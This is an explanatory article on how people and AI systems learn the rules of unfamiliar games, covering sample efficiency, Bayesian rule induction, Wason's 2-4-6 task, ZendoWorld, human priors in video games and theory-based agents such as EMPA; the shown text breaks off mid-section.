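# How quickly people and machines learn the rules of a new game, and what this shows about general intelligence

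## Rules, examples and the three kinds of learner

Rule induction is the inference of a general rule from particular examples or from the results of one's own actions. Children do it when they pick up a playground game by joining in, and scientists do it in their research. Psychologists and AI researchers often study it with unfamiliar games, because every move gives immediate feedback and nobody can have memorised the rules. They study sample efficiency, which is how little experience of a game a learner needs to reach a given level. People learn new games quickly. Neural networks were extremely slow for years, but recent AI models have largely caught up. Whether learning rules quickly is a mark of general intelligence is disputed, partly because people disagree about what counts as having learned a rule and how to count the experience.

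### A board, four buckets and a hidden rule

*The Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) introduced a game as a test for machine learning. The board has 36 squares, with a bucket at each corner, and holds nine pieces, each a star, triangle, square or circle in one of four colours. The player drags a piece to a bucket. If a hidden rule permits the move, the piece disappears; if not, it returns to its square. The rule might be that each shape has its own bucket, or that pieces must go into the buckets in clockwise order, whatever their shape or colour. When the board is clear, a new one appears with the same rule.

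Suppose a player drops a red star into the top-left bucket and it vanishes. The rule might be that stars go there, that red pieces do, that pieces from that corner of the board do, or that the first move of every board must go there. If a blue star from the far side of the board also vanishes there, that counts against several of these rules. A learner's hypothesis space is the set of rules it can consider, and its prior is whatever it favours or assumes before it sees any examples.

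*Language and Experience* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much of the difficulty of simple video games lies in finding the rules. It compared people with computer players that had ten lives per game. The computer players that started with a correct model of the game solved most games in their first life. The median participants, who had to find the rules by playing, solved nine of the ten games within ten lives. A neural network that learned only by trial and error solved no levels.

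Even a learner that has been given a rule in words may fail to follow it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-70B had to say whether all the numbers in a list were positive. The prompt included instructions to assume that they were, read from left to right, and change the answer at the first counterexample. This helped on short and medium-length lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew. The model dates from 2024 and is far behind the best models of 2026, so the result is better evidence that a model can fail to follow a rule it has been given than that current models still do.

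Playing a game well is a separate skill from learning its rules. Someone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still play badly years later. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted the moves up to a player's first win on a level separately from the moves in each later win on that level. People needed a median of 32 moves for a later win. The AI models reached their first wins about as fast as people did, but their later wins took medians of 45 to 88 moves. Some of the smaller models repeated their first winning route step for step, even after describing a shorter one.

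*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found a related split between college students and AI agents. The best students did better where success required a new strategy, and the agents did better where it required long action sequences or exact calculation. After a poor round, people set a personal best in the next round 33% of the time, while agents did so 22% of the time. A game score alone doesn't separate these abilities.

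### Predicting, acting and stating

A learner can show that it has learned a rule by predicting outcomes, acting on the rule, or stating it. The puzzle game Zendo involves all three. In the version in *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), the player builds a scene from coloured blocks to test an idea, predicts whether the scene obeys the hidden rule, and after a correct prediction may try to state the rule.

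The three signs don't always agree. Bier, Kantor and colleagues (2019), in *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?*, describe people who can define an even number correctly but still sort 798 with the odd ones. The opposite also happens. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) cites 1989 work by the psychologist Arthur Reber on people who learn rules they cannot afterwards put into words.

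Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*, asked players to guess the rule after every board but found the guesses "unreliable as measures of understanding". They instead scored people by their first run of ten correct moves. On their basic rules, a random move succeeds one time in four, so the chance of getting ten in a row by luck is about one in a million.

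Flawless play doesn't prove that a player has learned the rule. If red pieces may go into either top bucket, a player who wrongly believes that they must go into the top left one will never make a mistake.

The apparent gap between people and machines can also depend on which sign of learning is measured. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026), the player has to work out from accounts of earlier adventurers which weapon defeats which kind of guardian, then fetch the right one. People beat the strongest model by 13% on average when scored on efficient success, and by 30% when scored on stating the rule. The study recruited only seven people and tested fairly small models such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the sizes of these gaps deserve little weight.

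Most comparisons between people and machines rely on acting because a network that has learned a game by trial and error produces only moves. Its "rule" is spread across its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Bier and colleagues point out that it is hard to extract anything from these weights that a person could read.

### A person, a blank network and a pretrained model

Three kinds of learner recur in this research. One is a person, who arrives with years of experience of objects, goals and other games.

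Another kind of learner is a network trained only on the game. Its weights start as random numbers, and deep reinforcement learning adjusts them by trial and error so that the network collects more reward. In their 2023 study of the Game of Hidden Rules, Pulick and colleagues compared such networks with about 25 people per rule, each of whom played three to seven boards. In the sample run they plot for one person, the first streak of ten correct moves began at move 34. In their sample run for a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate how much reward each move will bring, the network made 305 errors over 4,000 boards.

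The third kind of learner is a pretrained model, which developers have trained on a large general corpus, mostly text, before it starts the game. It learns the game through in-context learning, using information in its input, such as a running record of moves and outcomes, without changing its weights. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act, do this best.

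Botos and colleagues tested all three kinds of learner on the same games. In one, which they call Zelda, the player must carry a key to a door while roaming creatures try to kill it. Everything on screen is a plain coloured shape, so the player has to find out what each shape represents.

| Learner | What it brings to the game | What changes as it plays | Median moves to first win on a level of Zelda |
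|---|---|---|---|
| Person | A lifetime of experience | Memory | 62 |
| Deep Q-network | Random weights | The weights | 23,940 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a reasoning model | Pretraining | The text in its input | 54 |

These figures cover only the levels that each player eventually won, which makes a player that fails the hard ones look better than it is. The reasoning model's prompt included general hints about grid games and about discovering rules. The researchers also helped the network by searching through 256 configurations for each game and keeping the best. These factors could easily explain the gap between 54 and 62, but they don't come close to explaining the gap of several hundredfold between the network and the other two.

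### What to count

Researchers count experience in several units. These include examples (a case together with its correct answer), moves (one action and its result) and episodes (one complete attempt, such as a board or a life). Others count minutes, or try to add up lifetime data, meaning everything the learner took in before the game began.

The gap between people and machines depends heavily on how learning speed is measured. The deep Q-network's 4,000 boards are several hundred times a person's three to seven. The difference in time is much smaller. People spent about 20 minutes on three rules, while a network's run generally took between half an hour and three hours on one processor core, and most runs had finished learning well before the end. Counting lifetime data changes the comparison again, because a pretrained model that learns in as few moves as a person has already processed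 far more text than anybody could read.

Which of two rules looks harder can depend on how difficulty is measured. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, trained networks from scratch on 18 rules. One rule gave each colour its own bucket, and another required the player to remove one piece of each shape in a fixed, repeating order. The shape-order rule looked about four times easier when difficulty was measured by the number of moves up to the first streak of ten correct ones (2,377 against 9,527). It looked over thirty times harder when difficulty was measured by the number of boards played until the error rate settled below a quarter (14,145 against 426). The measures differ in strictness as well as in unit, because a network can make ten correct moves in a row long before it plays whole boards reliably. But a paper could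 have reported either one alone as the difficulty of the rule.

### Why a few examples can be enough

A person who clears the board after a few dozen moves has seen a tiny part of what could happen on it. With 4 shapes, 4 colours and 36 squares, a piece can have 576 combinations of shape, colour and position. There are 4<sup>576</sup> rules that assign one bucket to each combination, nearly all of them patternless. A learner that found all these rules equally plausible could see the right bucket for 575 combinations and still have no idea about the last one, because the four rules that remained would each put it in a different bucket. A learner can use examples to predict new cases only if it excludes some rules in advance, or at least favours some over others.

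A standard result of computational learning theory gives the simplest version of this in numbers. Take a learner with a finite hypothesis space that picks any rule consistent with the examples so far. It has seen enough examples when

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of examples, H is the hypothesis space and |H| is the number of rules in it. ε is the highest acceptable error rate on new cases, δ is the acceptable chance of learning a rule with a higher error rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result assumes that the true rule is in H, that the answers are correct, and that the examples are independent random draws from the same source as the later cases.

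In the proof, a bad rule is one that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−εm</sup>. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e<sup>−εm</sup>. Requiring this bound to be no larger than δ gives the formula.

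With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of ending up with a rule that is right at least 90% of the time. To achieve this, it needs at most 100 examples if there are 1,024 possible rules, and at most 724 if there are 2<sup>100</sup>. The number of rules grows by a factor of more than a billion billion billion, but the number of examples grows only by a factor of about seven, because each doubling of the number of rules adds only about seven examples. The formula doesn't cover how long it takes to search through 2<sup>100</sup> rules for one that fits, which can be the harder problem. The bound is useless for the 4<sup>576</sup> bucket rules, because it comes to about 8,000 examples and only 576 cases exist.

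All of these are worst-case guarantees. They hold even if the learner always picks the strangest rule that fits, and they assume that it can't influence which examples it sees, though in a game it usually can. For example, *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) has language models propose their own test cases for a hidden category and gives them 20 turns to name it. If every yes-or-no test eliminated half of the remaining rules, a player would need ten tests to narrow 1,024 rules down to one.

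Learners gain more by treating some rules as more likely than others, an idea that Bayesian accounts of learning make precise. A player of the bucket game who guesses early that each shape has its own bucket has only 24 rules left to consider, and can find the true one with at most six refused moves. Much of this head start seems to come from concepts that people already have. Bier and colleagues gave people puzzles in which they had to say what separated one set of drawings from another. Over 95% solved the puzzle that contrasted triangles with circles, but only 36% solved one where the shapes on one side all narrowed in the middle, a geometrically simple property that has no everyday word.

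A blank network is also biased towards some rules by its designers' choices, sometimes unintentionally. Mathew and colleagues gave the same kind of network the same boards in two formats: a set of grids marking where each colour and each shape occurred, and a list of pieces with the colour, shape and position of each. On the rule that gives each colour its own bucket, the network needed 9,527 moves with the grids and 565 with the list. Some of that gain may come from the list format having only 36 possible moves instead of 144. But on the rule that sends each piece to the bucket nearest its quarter of the board, the network needed 273 moves with the grids and 667 with the list.

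## How people and machines infer a rule from a few examples

A learner that favours some rules over others still has to work out how far each example should change its mind. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) P(h′)

Here h is one rule and X is the set of examples. P(h) is the rule's prior probability. P(X | h), the likelihood, is the probability of getting those examples if the rule is true. P(h | X), the posterior, is the rule's probability given the examples. The sum runs over every rule h′ in the hypothesis space, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

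### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum used a simple game to test whether people generalise roughly like this. A computer program accepts only some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees one or more accepted numbers, drawn at random, and judges which others the program would accept.

Suppose the first example is 16. The program might accept powers of two, of which there are seven in the range (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), or even numbers, of which there are 50. A random draw produces 16 with probability 1/7 under the first rule and 1/50 under the second, so the example favours powers of two by about 7 to 1. In general, each example that fits rule h has probability 1/|h|, where |h| is how many numbers the rule accepts. For n examples that all fit,

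P(X | h) = (1/|h|)<sup>n</sup>

A rule has zero likelihood if any example breaks it. Among rules that fit every example, those covering fewer numbers have a higher likelihood, and their advantage multiplies with each example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. There are 50 even numbers from 1 to 100 but only 7 powers of two, so 16, 8, 2 and 64 together favour powers of two by (50/7)<sup>4</sup>, or about 2,600 to 1. A program that accepted every even number could have produced those four, but it would be quite a coincidence. Even somebody whose prior made "even numbers" ten times as likely as "powers of two" would now favour powers of two by about 260 to 1.

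The size principle alone can't explain why people prefer plain powers of two to "powers of two except 4 and 32". The second rule covers only five numbers, so the same four examples favour it by nearly 4 to 1. People's preference for the first must come from the prior. Tenenbaum's model excludes rules with such exceptions. Its hypothesis space has 5,083 rules, nearly all of them intervals such as "16 to 23", plus a few familiar mathematical properties such as squares, primes and multiples of small numbers. The model divides half of the prior probability equally among the mathematical rules and spreads the other half over the intervals, favouring medium-sized ones.

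To predict whether the program will accept a new number, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that accept it. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, a single rule has almost all the probability, so the predictions are close to a plain yes or no. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the most probable rules are overlapping intervals of similar size. "16 to 23" is only about 2.4 times as probable as "15 to 24", so many intervals keep some probability, and the predictions fade gradually with distance from the examples. The same calculation thus produces both rule-following and judgments by similarity, which psychologists had often treated as two separate mental processes.

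Tenenbaum's eight participants showed both patterns. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in their average ratings. A version that didn't use the sizes of the rules accounted for 74%, and one that used only the smallest rule that fitted the examples accounted for 47%.

### A larger test of the model

Tenenbaum's model fits people's answers much less closely on a bigger dataset that Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi published in 2016, with 272,700 answers about 255 sets of examples. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) found that the model had a correlation of only 0.66 with people's answers on 51 of those sets, which corresponds to about 44% of the variation. Some drop was to be expected, because the dataset has only about eleven answers per question, which makes its averages noisy, and many of its example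 sets are less clear-cut than powers of two. But noise can't explain the whole drop, because a neural network reached 0.81 on the same answers. Lake and colleagues had first trained this network to imitate Tenenbaum's model and then adjusted it using people's answers to other sets.

The weak point seems to be how the model weighs examples. When Lake and colleagues refitted the prior probability of every rule, the correlation rose only to 0.67. When they also dropped the assumption that a rule makes all its numbers equally likely, it rose to 0.78, but that version had over half a million parameters and could have captured other patterns too. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that a version without the size principle fitted the same dataset slightly better than the original. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven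 theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), AI agents searched for better models of these answers, and one they found gives each example less weight than an ideal Bayesian would.

Other work also supports the size principle. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested it more directly and found that it applied broadly across varied datasets. People probably favour smaller rules, but far less strongly than odds of 2,600 to 1 would suggest.

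Bazigaran and Sohn also gave the number game to o1-mini, an early reasoning model from 2024. From a single example, it barely generalised beyond the number it had seen, whereas people also guessed nearby numbers and numbers that shared a property with the example. With four examples, its answers came about as close to the Bayesian model's as people's did. These results are little evidence of how the models of 2026 would perform. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) used a language model differently. To predict people's number-game judgments, it had the language model propose candidate rules in English, then weighed them using Bayes' rule.

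### When learners choose their own examples

The size principle applies only to examples drawn at random from the rule. If a player asks "does the program accept 8?", the answer is certain to be yes under both "powers of two" and "even numbers", so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. A learner who picks the tests can only eliminate rules, so the choice of tests matters a great deal.

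The classic experiment on this is Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task from 1960, which *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a hidden rule. They proposed further triples, learned whether each one obeyed it, and announced the rule when they felt ready. Only six got it right at the first attempt, and 21 eventually did. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". A typical wrong guess is "even numbers going up by two", and a typical test of it is 8, 10, 12. That triple fits both rules, so it can't show that the guess is wrong.

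The wrong guess, consecutive even numbers, is reasonable at the start. If the numbers stop at 100, 48 triples fit that rule, while 161,700 fit the actual rule of any increasing numbers. If Wason had picked a triple at random from those that fit his rule, 2, 4, 6 would have been more than 3,000 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, but he didn't pick it at random.

Many psychologists took the results as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for one's beliefs instead of evidence against them. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha disputed this. As *FALSIFYBENCH* sets out, they distinguished positive tests, which the player's current guess says should get a yes, from negative tests, which it says should get a no. Which kind can expose an error depends on how the guess relates to the true rule, and the number game shows why:

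| Player's guess | True rule | A test that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of five | Multiples of ten | 15, a positive test: the player expects yes and gets no |
| Multiples of ten | Multiples of five | 15, a negative test: the player expects no and gets yes |

Negative tests can't reveal that a guess is too broad, because everything outside the guess is also outside the rule, and positive tests can't reveal that a guess is too narrow, because everything that fits the guess also fits the rule. Wason's task was close to the worst case for positive testing because it combined a very broad rule with an example that suggested a narrow one. Positive testing could still work well in ordinary life, even though it fails on this task.

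This defence is convincing for people's first guesses, but less so for what they did afterwards. If every positive test has got a yes and the guess still turns out to be wrong, the player has good reason to suspect that it is too narrow, and should start testing examples that don't fit it. Among people whose first announcement was wrong, those who got the second right had made one negative test for every two positive ones, while those who failed again had made about one for every five. The groups were small, but the result suggests that some people kept up positive testing after it had stopped making sense.

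Language models show a similar pattern. Jhaveri and colleagues gave puzzles of this kind to eleven versions of language models, with up to 45 turns per puzzle. The six that reasoned before answering found the rule 42% of the time on average. Prompts adapted from research on people, such as asking for two rules at once (one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't), raised this to 56%. Other factors besides negative testing matter too, since Qwen3-32B solved more puzzles with reasoning on than off (41% against 33%), even though a much smaller share of its tests were negative with reasoning on.

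*FALSIFYBENCH* used categories instead of numbers and always began with examples from a narrower category than the hidden one, for instance three vertebrates when the answer was "animals". The best of its 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, named 75% of the categories, and only 27% of its tests were positive. The models without extended reasoning made positive tests 66% to 82% of the time, and none named more than 41% of the categories. The benchmark's design makes positive tests nearly useless, so these figures show which models adapted to it, not that negative testing is better in general.

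### Thinking of the rule in the first place

Tenenbaum's model compares all 5,083 rules at once, but a person has to think of a rule before weighing it. One example set that Lake and colleagues examined was 66 and 78. Both are multiples of six, and since only 16 numbers up to 100 are, the size principle favours that rule over "even numbers" by nearly 10 to 1. The Bayesian model gave "multiples of six" a 53% probability. People mostly missed the rule or found it unconvincing, and the simplest explanation is that many never thought of it.

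In richer games nobody could list all the possible rules, so players have to build them from parts. The psychologist Neil Bramley and colleagues based a 2018 experiment on one such game, the puzzle game Zendo, in which players made their own examples to tell possible rules apart. In a later study from Bramley's laboratory, *Active inductive inference in children and adults* (2023), 54 children, aged about nine on average, and 50 adults tested and guessed a series of hidden rules. The children ran more elaborate tests than the adults and proposed more varied and much more complex rules, but they found simple explanations less reliably. The study attributes this to the children's less finely tuned way of constructing ideas. In Bayesian terms, their prior seems to have been flatter, which would make strange rules easier to find and simple ones harder.

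*Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) proposes an account of how people search for a rule, treating each rule as a small computer program. The experiment used 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another. On each trial, a participant saw a list, typed what they thought the rule would produce, and then saw the correct answer, for up to eleven trials per rule. An easy rule turns 1, 3, 9, 7 into 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7, and nearly everyone learned it within three examples. A hard rule turns 7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6 into 0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3. The output is the third, second and first items, then always the number 4, then the fifth and seventh items. About half of the participants never learned this rule, and the others usually needed three to five examples.

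The analysis covered 389 people and counted a rule as learned from the point after which a person made no more mistakes. For 54 of the 100 rules, at least half of the learners did so within eight trials. Average accuracy was 52%, ranging from 4% to 87% depending on the rule. Programming experience made little difference, as people with none averaged 49% and those with substantial experience averaged 53%.

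A computer can search for such rules by assembling programs out of basic operations, such as "take the first item" or "add", and checking each program against the examples. But the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Rule and colleagues' model, called MPL, also has operations that revise existing programs. On the doubling rule, it can start with a program that has only memorised the examples. One operation splits each example into steps, so that a list starting with 1 gives 1, 1 and then whatever the rest of the list gives, and a list starting with 3 gives 3, 3 and then whatever the rest gives. Another operation compares these statements, keeps what they share and puts a variable wherever they differ. The result is "write the first item twice, then do the same to the rest". Because the operations use patterns in the examples, the model can skip a vast number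 of programs that don't fit them.

With 500,000 search steps per trial, both MPL and Fleet, an otherwise similar program searcher without the revising operations, matched people's performance. With only 5,000 steps, MPL kept at least 84% of its acquisition rate, while Fleet's fell sharply. Even with 20 steps per trial, MPL stayed within the range of human performance. Performance with few steps matters because people don't have time for a long search. Their median response took 14.7 seconds, and a quarter of responses took more than 29.5. Rule and colleagues estimate that a slow responder could complete 3,000 to 6,000 steps if each took 5 to 10 milliseconds, but only 30 to 60 if each took half a second to a second.

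The results are good evidence that people use shortcuts of this general kind, but weaker evidence that they use these particular ones. Rule and colleagues deliberately chose rules that mostly suited MPL's operations. MPL did badly on rules that needed a form of repetition it had no operation for. It made no correct predictions on 12 of the rules, 11 of them of this type. People averaged well above 50% on some rules that MPL did badly on, such as reversing a list or adding up its items, so they evidently have a larger set of shortcuts than the model does.

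### ZendoWorld

*Playing ZendoWorld*, from July 2026, tested people and AI agents on the whole process of building tests, predicting results and stating the rule. Each game starts with two scenes, one that obeys the hidden rule and one that doesn't. There are about 10<sup>18</sup> possible scenes, each containing one to seven blocks, wedges and pyramids in up to three colours and various positions. Players may guess the rule only after correctly predicting the result for one of their own scenes. If the guess is wrong, the game shows a scene it misclassifies, and the player goes back to experimenting. To win, the player must state a rule logically equivalent to the hidden one before the game has shown more than 30 scenes.

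The rules ranged from "at least three blue pieces" to "an even number of red pieces pointing at flat pieces". Nineteen people played six of the games, and the agents played all 28. The table shows the people's results, the best result for each of two agent designs, and the results of the agent that labelled scenes most accurately and of an agent with built-in knowledge of the game.

| Player | How it looks for the rule | Games won | Own scenes predicted correctly |
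|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 73.3% | 53.9% |
| Prompted model (GPT-5 mini) | Looks at the images and proposes a rule directly | 35.7% | 52.5% |
| Program search (GPT-5.6 Terra) | The model names concepts it sees, and a search combines them into rules | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| Bayesian agent (Qwen3.8-27B) | Keeps 25 rules in English and reweights them after each scene | 15.7% | 80.7% |
| Agent with built-in knowledge | Searches a language designed for Zendo rules, with vision trained on its scenes | 92.1% | 70.8% |

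The gap of nearly 38 points between people and the best agents without built-in knowledge is only a rough measure. People and agents played different sets of games, and people's scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36.9 points. The people were unpaid volunteers from the researchers' institution; five played all six games and four played only one. The two GPT models ran at low reasoning effort, so they may well be capable of more. Still, people also did better than these agents on the six games that both played, especially on the harder rules.

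Much of the gap comes from vision. When the agents received exact written descriptions instead of images, the best result rose to 58.6%, achieved by GPT-5.6 Terra when prompted directly. One program-search agent's score rose from 10.7% to 56.4%. The Bayesian agent hardly improved overall, so vision was not its main problem.

That agent predicted its own scenes far better than people did but won far less often. One reason is that it predicts by a weighted vote of its 25 rules, much as Tenenbaum's model sums over hypotheses. The vote can be right on most scenes even if none of the 25 rules is correct, but winning requires one exact rule. On the six games that people also played, the Bayesian agent won only with the simplest type of rule. The sample bound in the previous section has the same limitation, since it guarantees only a rule that is right on most new cases, which may not be the true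 rule.

The other reason is that players choose the scenes they predict. A player learns most from a scene when the remaining rules are evenly split on the answer, so that the player can only guess. A yes-or-no answer that the player can predict with 90% confidence carries less than half as much information. High accuracy can therefore be a sign that a player is choosing uninformative scenes. With either GPT model, more than a quarter of the Bayesian agent's proposals exactly repeated an earlier scene. In the written version with GPT-5.6 Terra, its scenes yielded less than 0.2 bits of information on average, compared with 0.39 for random scenes and 0.54 for those of the agent with built-in knowledge.

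But a player can have low accuracy without experimenting well. The directly prompted model also predicted its scenes at close to chance, and its scenes were about as uninformative as the Bayesian agent's. The information measurements cover only the agents, so people's 53.9% accuracy could reflect informative tests, careless predictions or both. There is some evidence that people kept better track of what they had seen. The rules they guessed fitted about 90% of the scenes so far, while those of the Bayesian and program-search agents fitted under 80% for most of the game.

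Better experiments alone probably wouldn't close the gap either. In the written version, the agent with built-in knowledge won 135 of 140 games when it chose its scenes carefully and 134 when it generated them at random. With either method, it lost all five games in which the rule was "the same number of blue and red pieces", because the researchers had deliberately left that concept out of the agent's language.

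## How people learn an unfamiliar video game in minutes

The people who played Zendo knew the aim of the game, but a newcomer to a video game often has to discover the aim as well as the rules. *Human Learning in Atari*, a 2017 study by Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, contains some of the first systematic records of how people do this. The researchers gave 127 people one of four Atari games that they hadn't played before. They told the players only that the arrow keys and the space bar worked, and asked them to figure out the rest and play for at least 15 minutes.

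People scored above random play within the first minute. Within the 15 minutes, they reached "expert" level in three of the four games and were approaching it in the fourth. The expert was a game tester at the AI company DeepMind who had practised each game for two hours. The comparison slightly favours the beginners, because the study recorded each beginner's best score so far but the expert's average score.

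The study also compared people with a Double DQN, a refined version of the deep Q-network. In all four games, people took only a few minutes to pass the score the network reached after 115 hours of play. In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed the score it reached after 920 hours. The final scores were expected, because the researchers had picked two games in which people beat the fully trained network and two in which they don't. But people learned faster in both kinds of game.

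The network also had to learn to see, which people can already do when they start. That explains at most part of the gap in learning speed, because people learn orders of magnitude faster even when the comparison starts from equal scores (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025, *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*).

### What instructions and demonstrations add

In Frostbite, the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. People who started without help averaged 356 points in their first episode and took about five minutes to reach 1,000 points. A second group first watched an 86-second video of a fairly good player and averaged 1,144. A third group read the game's original manual and averaged 1,848.

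People who watched the video could have copied what they saw, but those who read the manual had to work out their own moves from what was mostly a description of the objects and the goal. This supports Tsividis and colleagues' view that people build a mental model of a game and use it to plan.

Advice from other players also helps. In *Language and Experience*, it cut the median number of attempts that people needed from 4 to 2.25. But advice can also stop people from learning. One player, whose adviser had wrongly called the green blocks dangerous, never touched them in three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average.

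A fourth group in the Frostbite experiment played with the animals blurred into blobs. They averaged 417 points, so the blurring did not detectably hurt their scores. The researchers had predicted that knowledge of particular things, such as birds or keys, would matter little for fast learning, and this result seems to support them. But players could still recognise the ice, the water and the igloo, and knowing about real birds is little help in a game where birds push the player's character.

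### Redrawing a game to hide its meaning

Hiding a game's pictures has a large effect when the pictures do make sense. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game in which the player climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, and takes a key to a door. They then made versions that looked or behaved differently but had the same underlying structure and shortest route to the door. They recruited 120 people for each version and did not explain the goal to them.

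| Version | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Screen turned on its side, so that things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 |
| Empty space filled with textures that resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes and fire for ladders | 6.1 |
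| Textured empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues removed together | 20 |

The pictures had mainly helped people guess the aim. Nearly everyone who played the original went to the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The plain blocks still stood out from the background, so players could investigate each one. The decoys removed that clue too. Players died three times on average in the original, 11 times with plain blocks alone, and about 20 times with the decoys added.

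Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior is that visibly distinct things are worth exploring, followed by the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. This ranking is less secure than it looks, because the two versions behind it each removed a cue from a game that already lacked another. Replacing the pictures with plain blocks added 2.5 minutes, and adding decoys to the blocks added another 3.4, which supports the ranking. But the order reverses in relative terms, because the blocks multiplied the time by 2.4 and the decoys multiplied it by only another 1.8.

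Removing everything had a much clearer effect. People took about 11 times as long as in the original game and wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. The true effect may be even larger, because so many people gave up that the researchers had to more than double the pay.

To check whether the redrawn screens were simply harder for any learner to process, the researchers trained a network on similar versions of a smaller game, using a method that rewards curiosity. Hiding the meaning of objects, adding decoys or disguising the platforms made no significant difference to the network. Only the version without visual similarity slowed it down, to nearly twice as many moves. The researchers put this down to the network's design, which implicitly treats similar-looking patches of the screen alike. The network therefore had one of the same priors as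 people, but it still learned far more slowly. In an early version of the experiment, it needed about 4 million actions whether or not the game looked meaningful, while people needed about 3,000 when it did and 6,500 when it didn't.

Priors can also make people miss rewards. In another small game, which contained a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards, all 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

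### Core knowledge

Some of these priors may date from infancy. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others argue that infants have core knowledge, a small set of early expectations about objects, agents, number and space that later learning builds on. Much of the evidence comes from measuring how long infants look at events, since they tend to look longer at what they don't expect.

According to research that Dubey and colleagues review, two-month-old infants already expect an object to move as a connected, bounded whole. Gergely Csibra reported in 2008 that infants of six and a half months can attribute goals even to inanimate things. Karen Wynn tested infants' sense of number in 1992. Five-month-olds saw a doll disappear behind a screen and a hand add a second doll. They looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one doll than when it revealed two. Linda Hermer and Spelke tested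 toddlers' sense of space in 1994 by hiding a toy in a corner of a rectangular room and turning the toddlers around until they lost their bearings. The toddlers searched the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one about equally, even when a coloured wall distinguished them. They seemed to rely on the shape of the room alone.

Looking time is an indirect measure, and psychologists still disagree about how much of this knowledge is innate and how much infants learn in their first months. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire the priors they ranked highest first, starting with a notion of objects, then grouping by similarity, then recognising particular kinds of thing. With so few priors to rank, the match could easily be a coincidence. Adults have also learned conventions from other games, such as that moving up or to the right usually means progress, and the experiment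 didn't test how much those contribute.

### A language for describing games

A list of priors doesn't explain how people use them to learn a particular game's rules. To test an explanation, researchers need to state the priors precisely enough for a computer to learn with them. Many have used the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which the computer scientist Tom Schaul designed in 2013 for simple games on a grid. A VGDL description has three main parts, and a separate map gives the layout of each level.

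The first part lists the kinds of object and how each moves by itself. The second gives the rules for what happens when two objects touch, and the third gives the conditions for winning and losing. A description of Zelda might list an avatar (the figure the player controls), a key, a door and some roaming creatures. Its contact rules would let the avatar pick up the key, make the door vanish if the avatar holds a key, and let a creature destroy the avatar. The player would win when no doors remained and lose when no avatar remained.

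To learn a game, in these terms, is to work out its description from what happens on the screen.

### How EMPA learns a game

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a computer player that does this, called the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent, or EMPA. It uses an approach called theory-based reinforcement learning, in which a "theory" is a model of what kinds of object exist, what they do to one another and how the game ends.

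EMPA's hypothesis space is a restricted set of VGDL descriptions. An object can stay still, move at random, fly in a straight line, or chase or avoid something. Contact can have 14 types of effect, such as pushing, destroying, teleporting or picking up, and an effect may depend on what the avatar is carrying. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible descriptions. Even so, about 125 yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify the right one if each halved the possibilities.

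EMPA treats all descriptions as equally likely at the start and updates them with Bayes' rule. Its likelihood splits into three factors, one for each part of the description:

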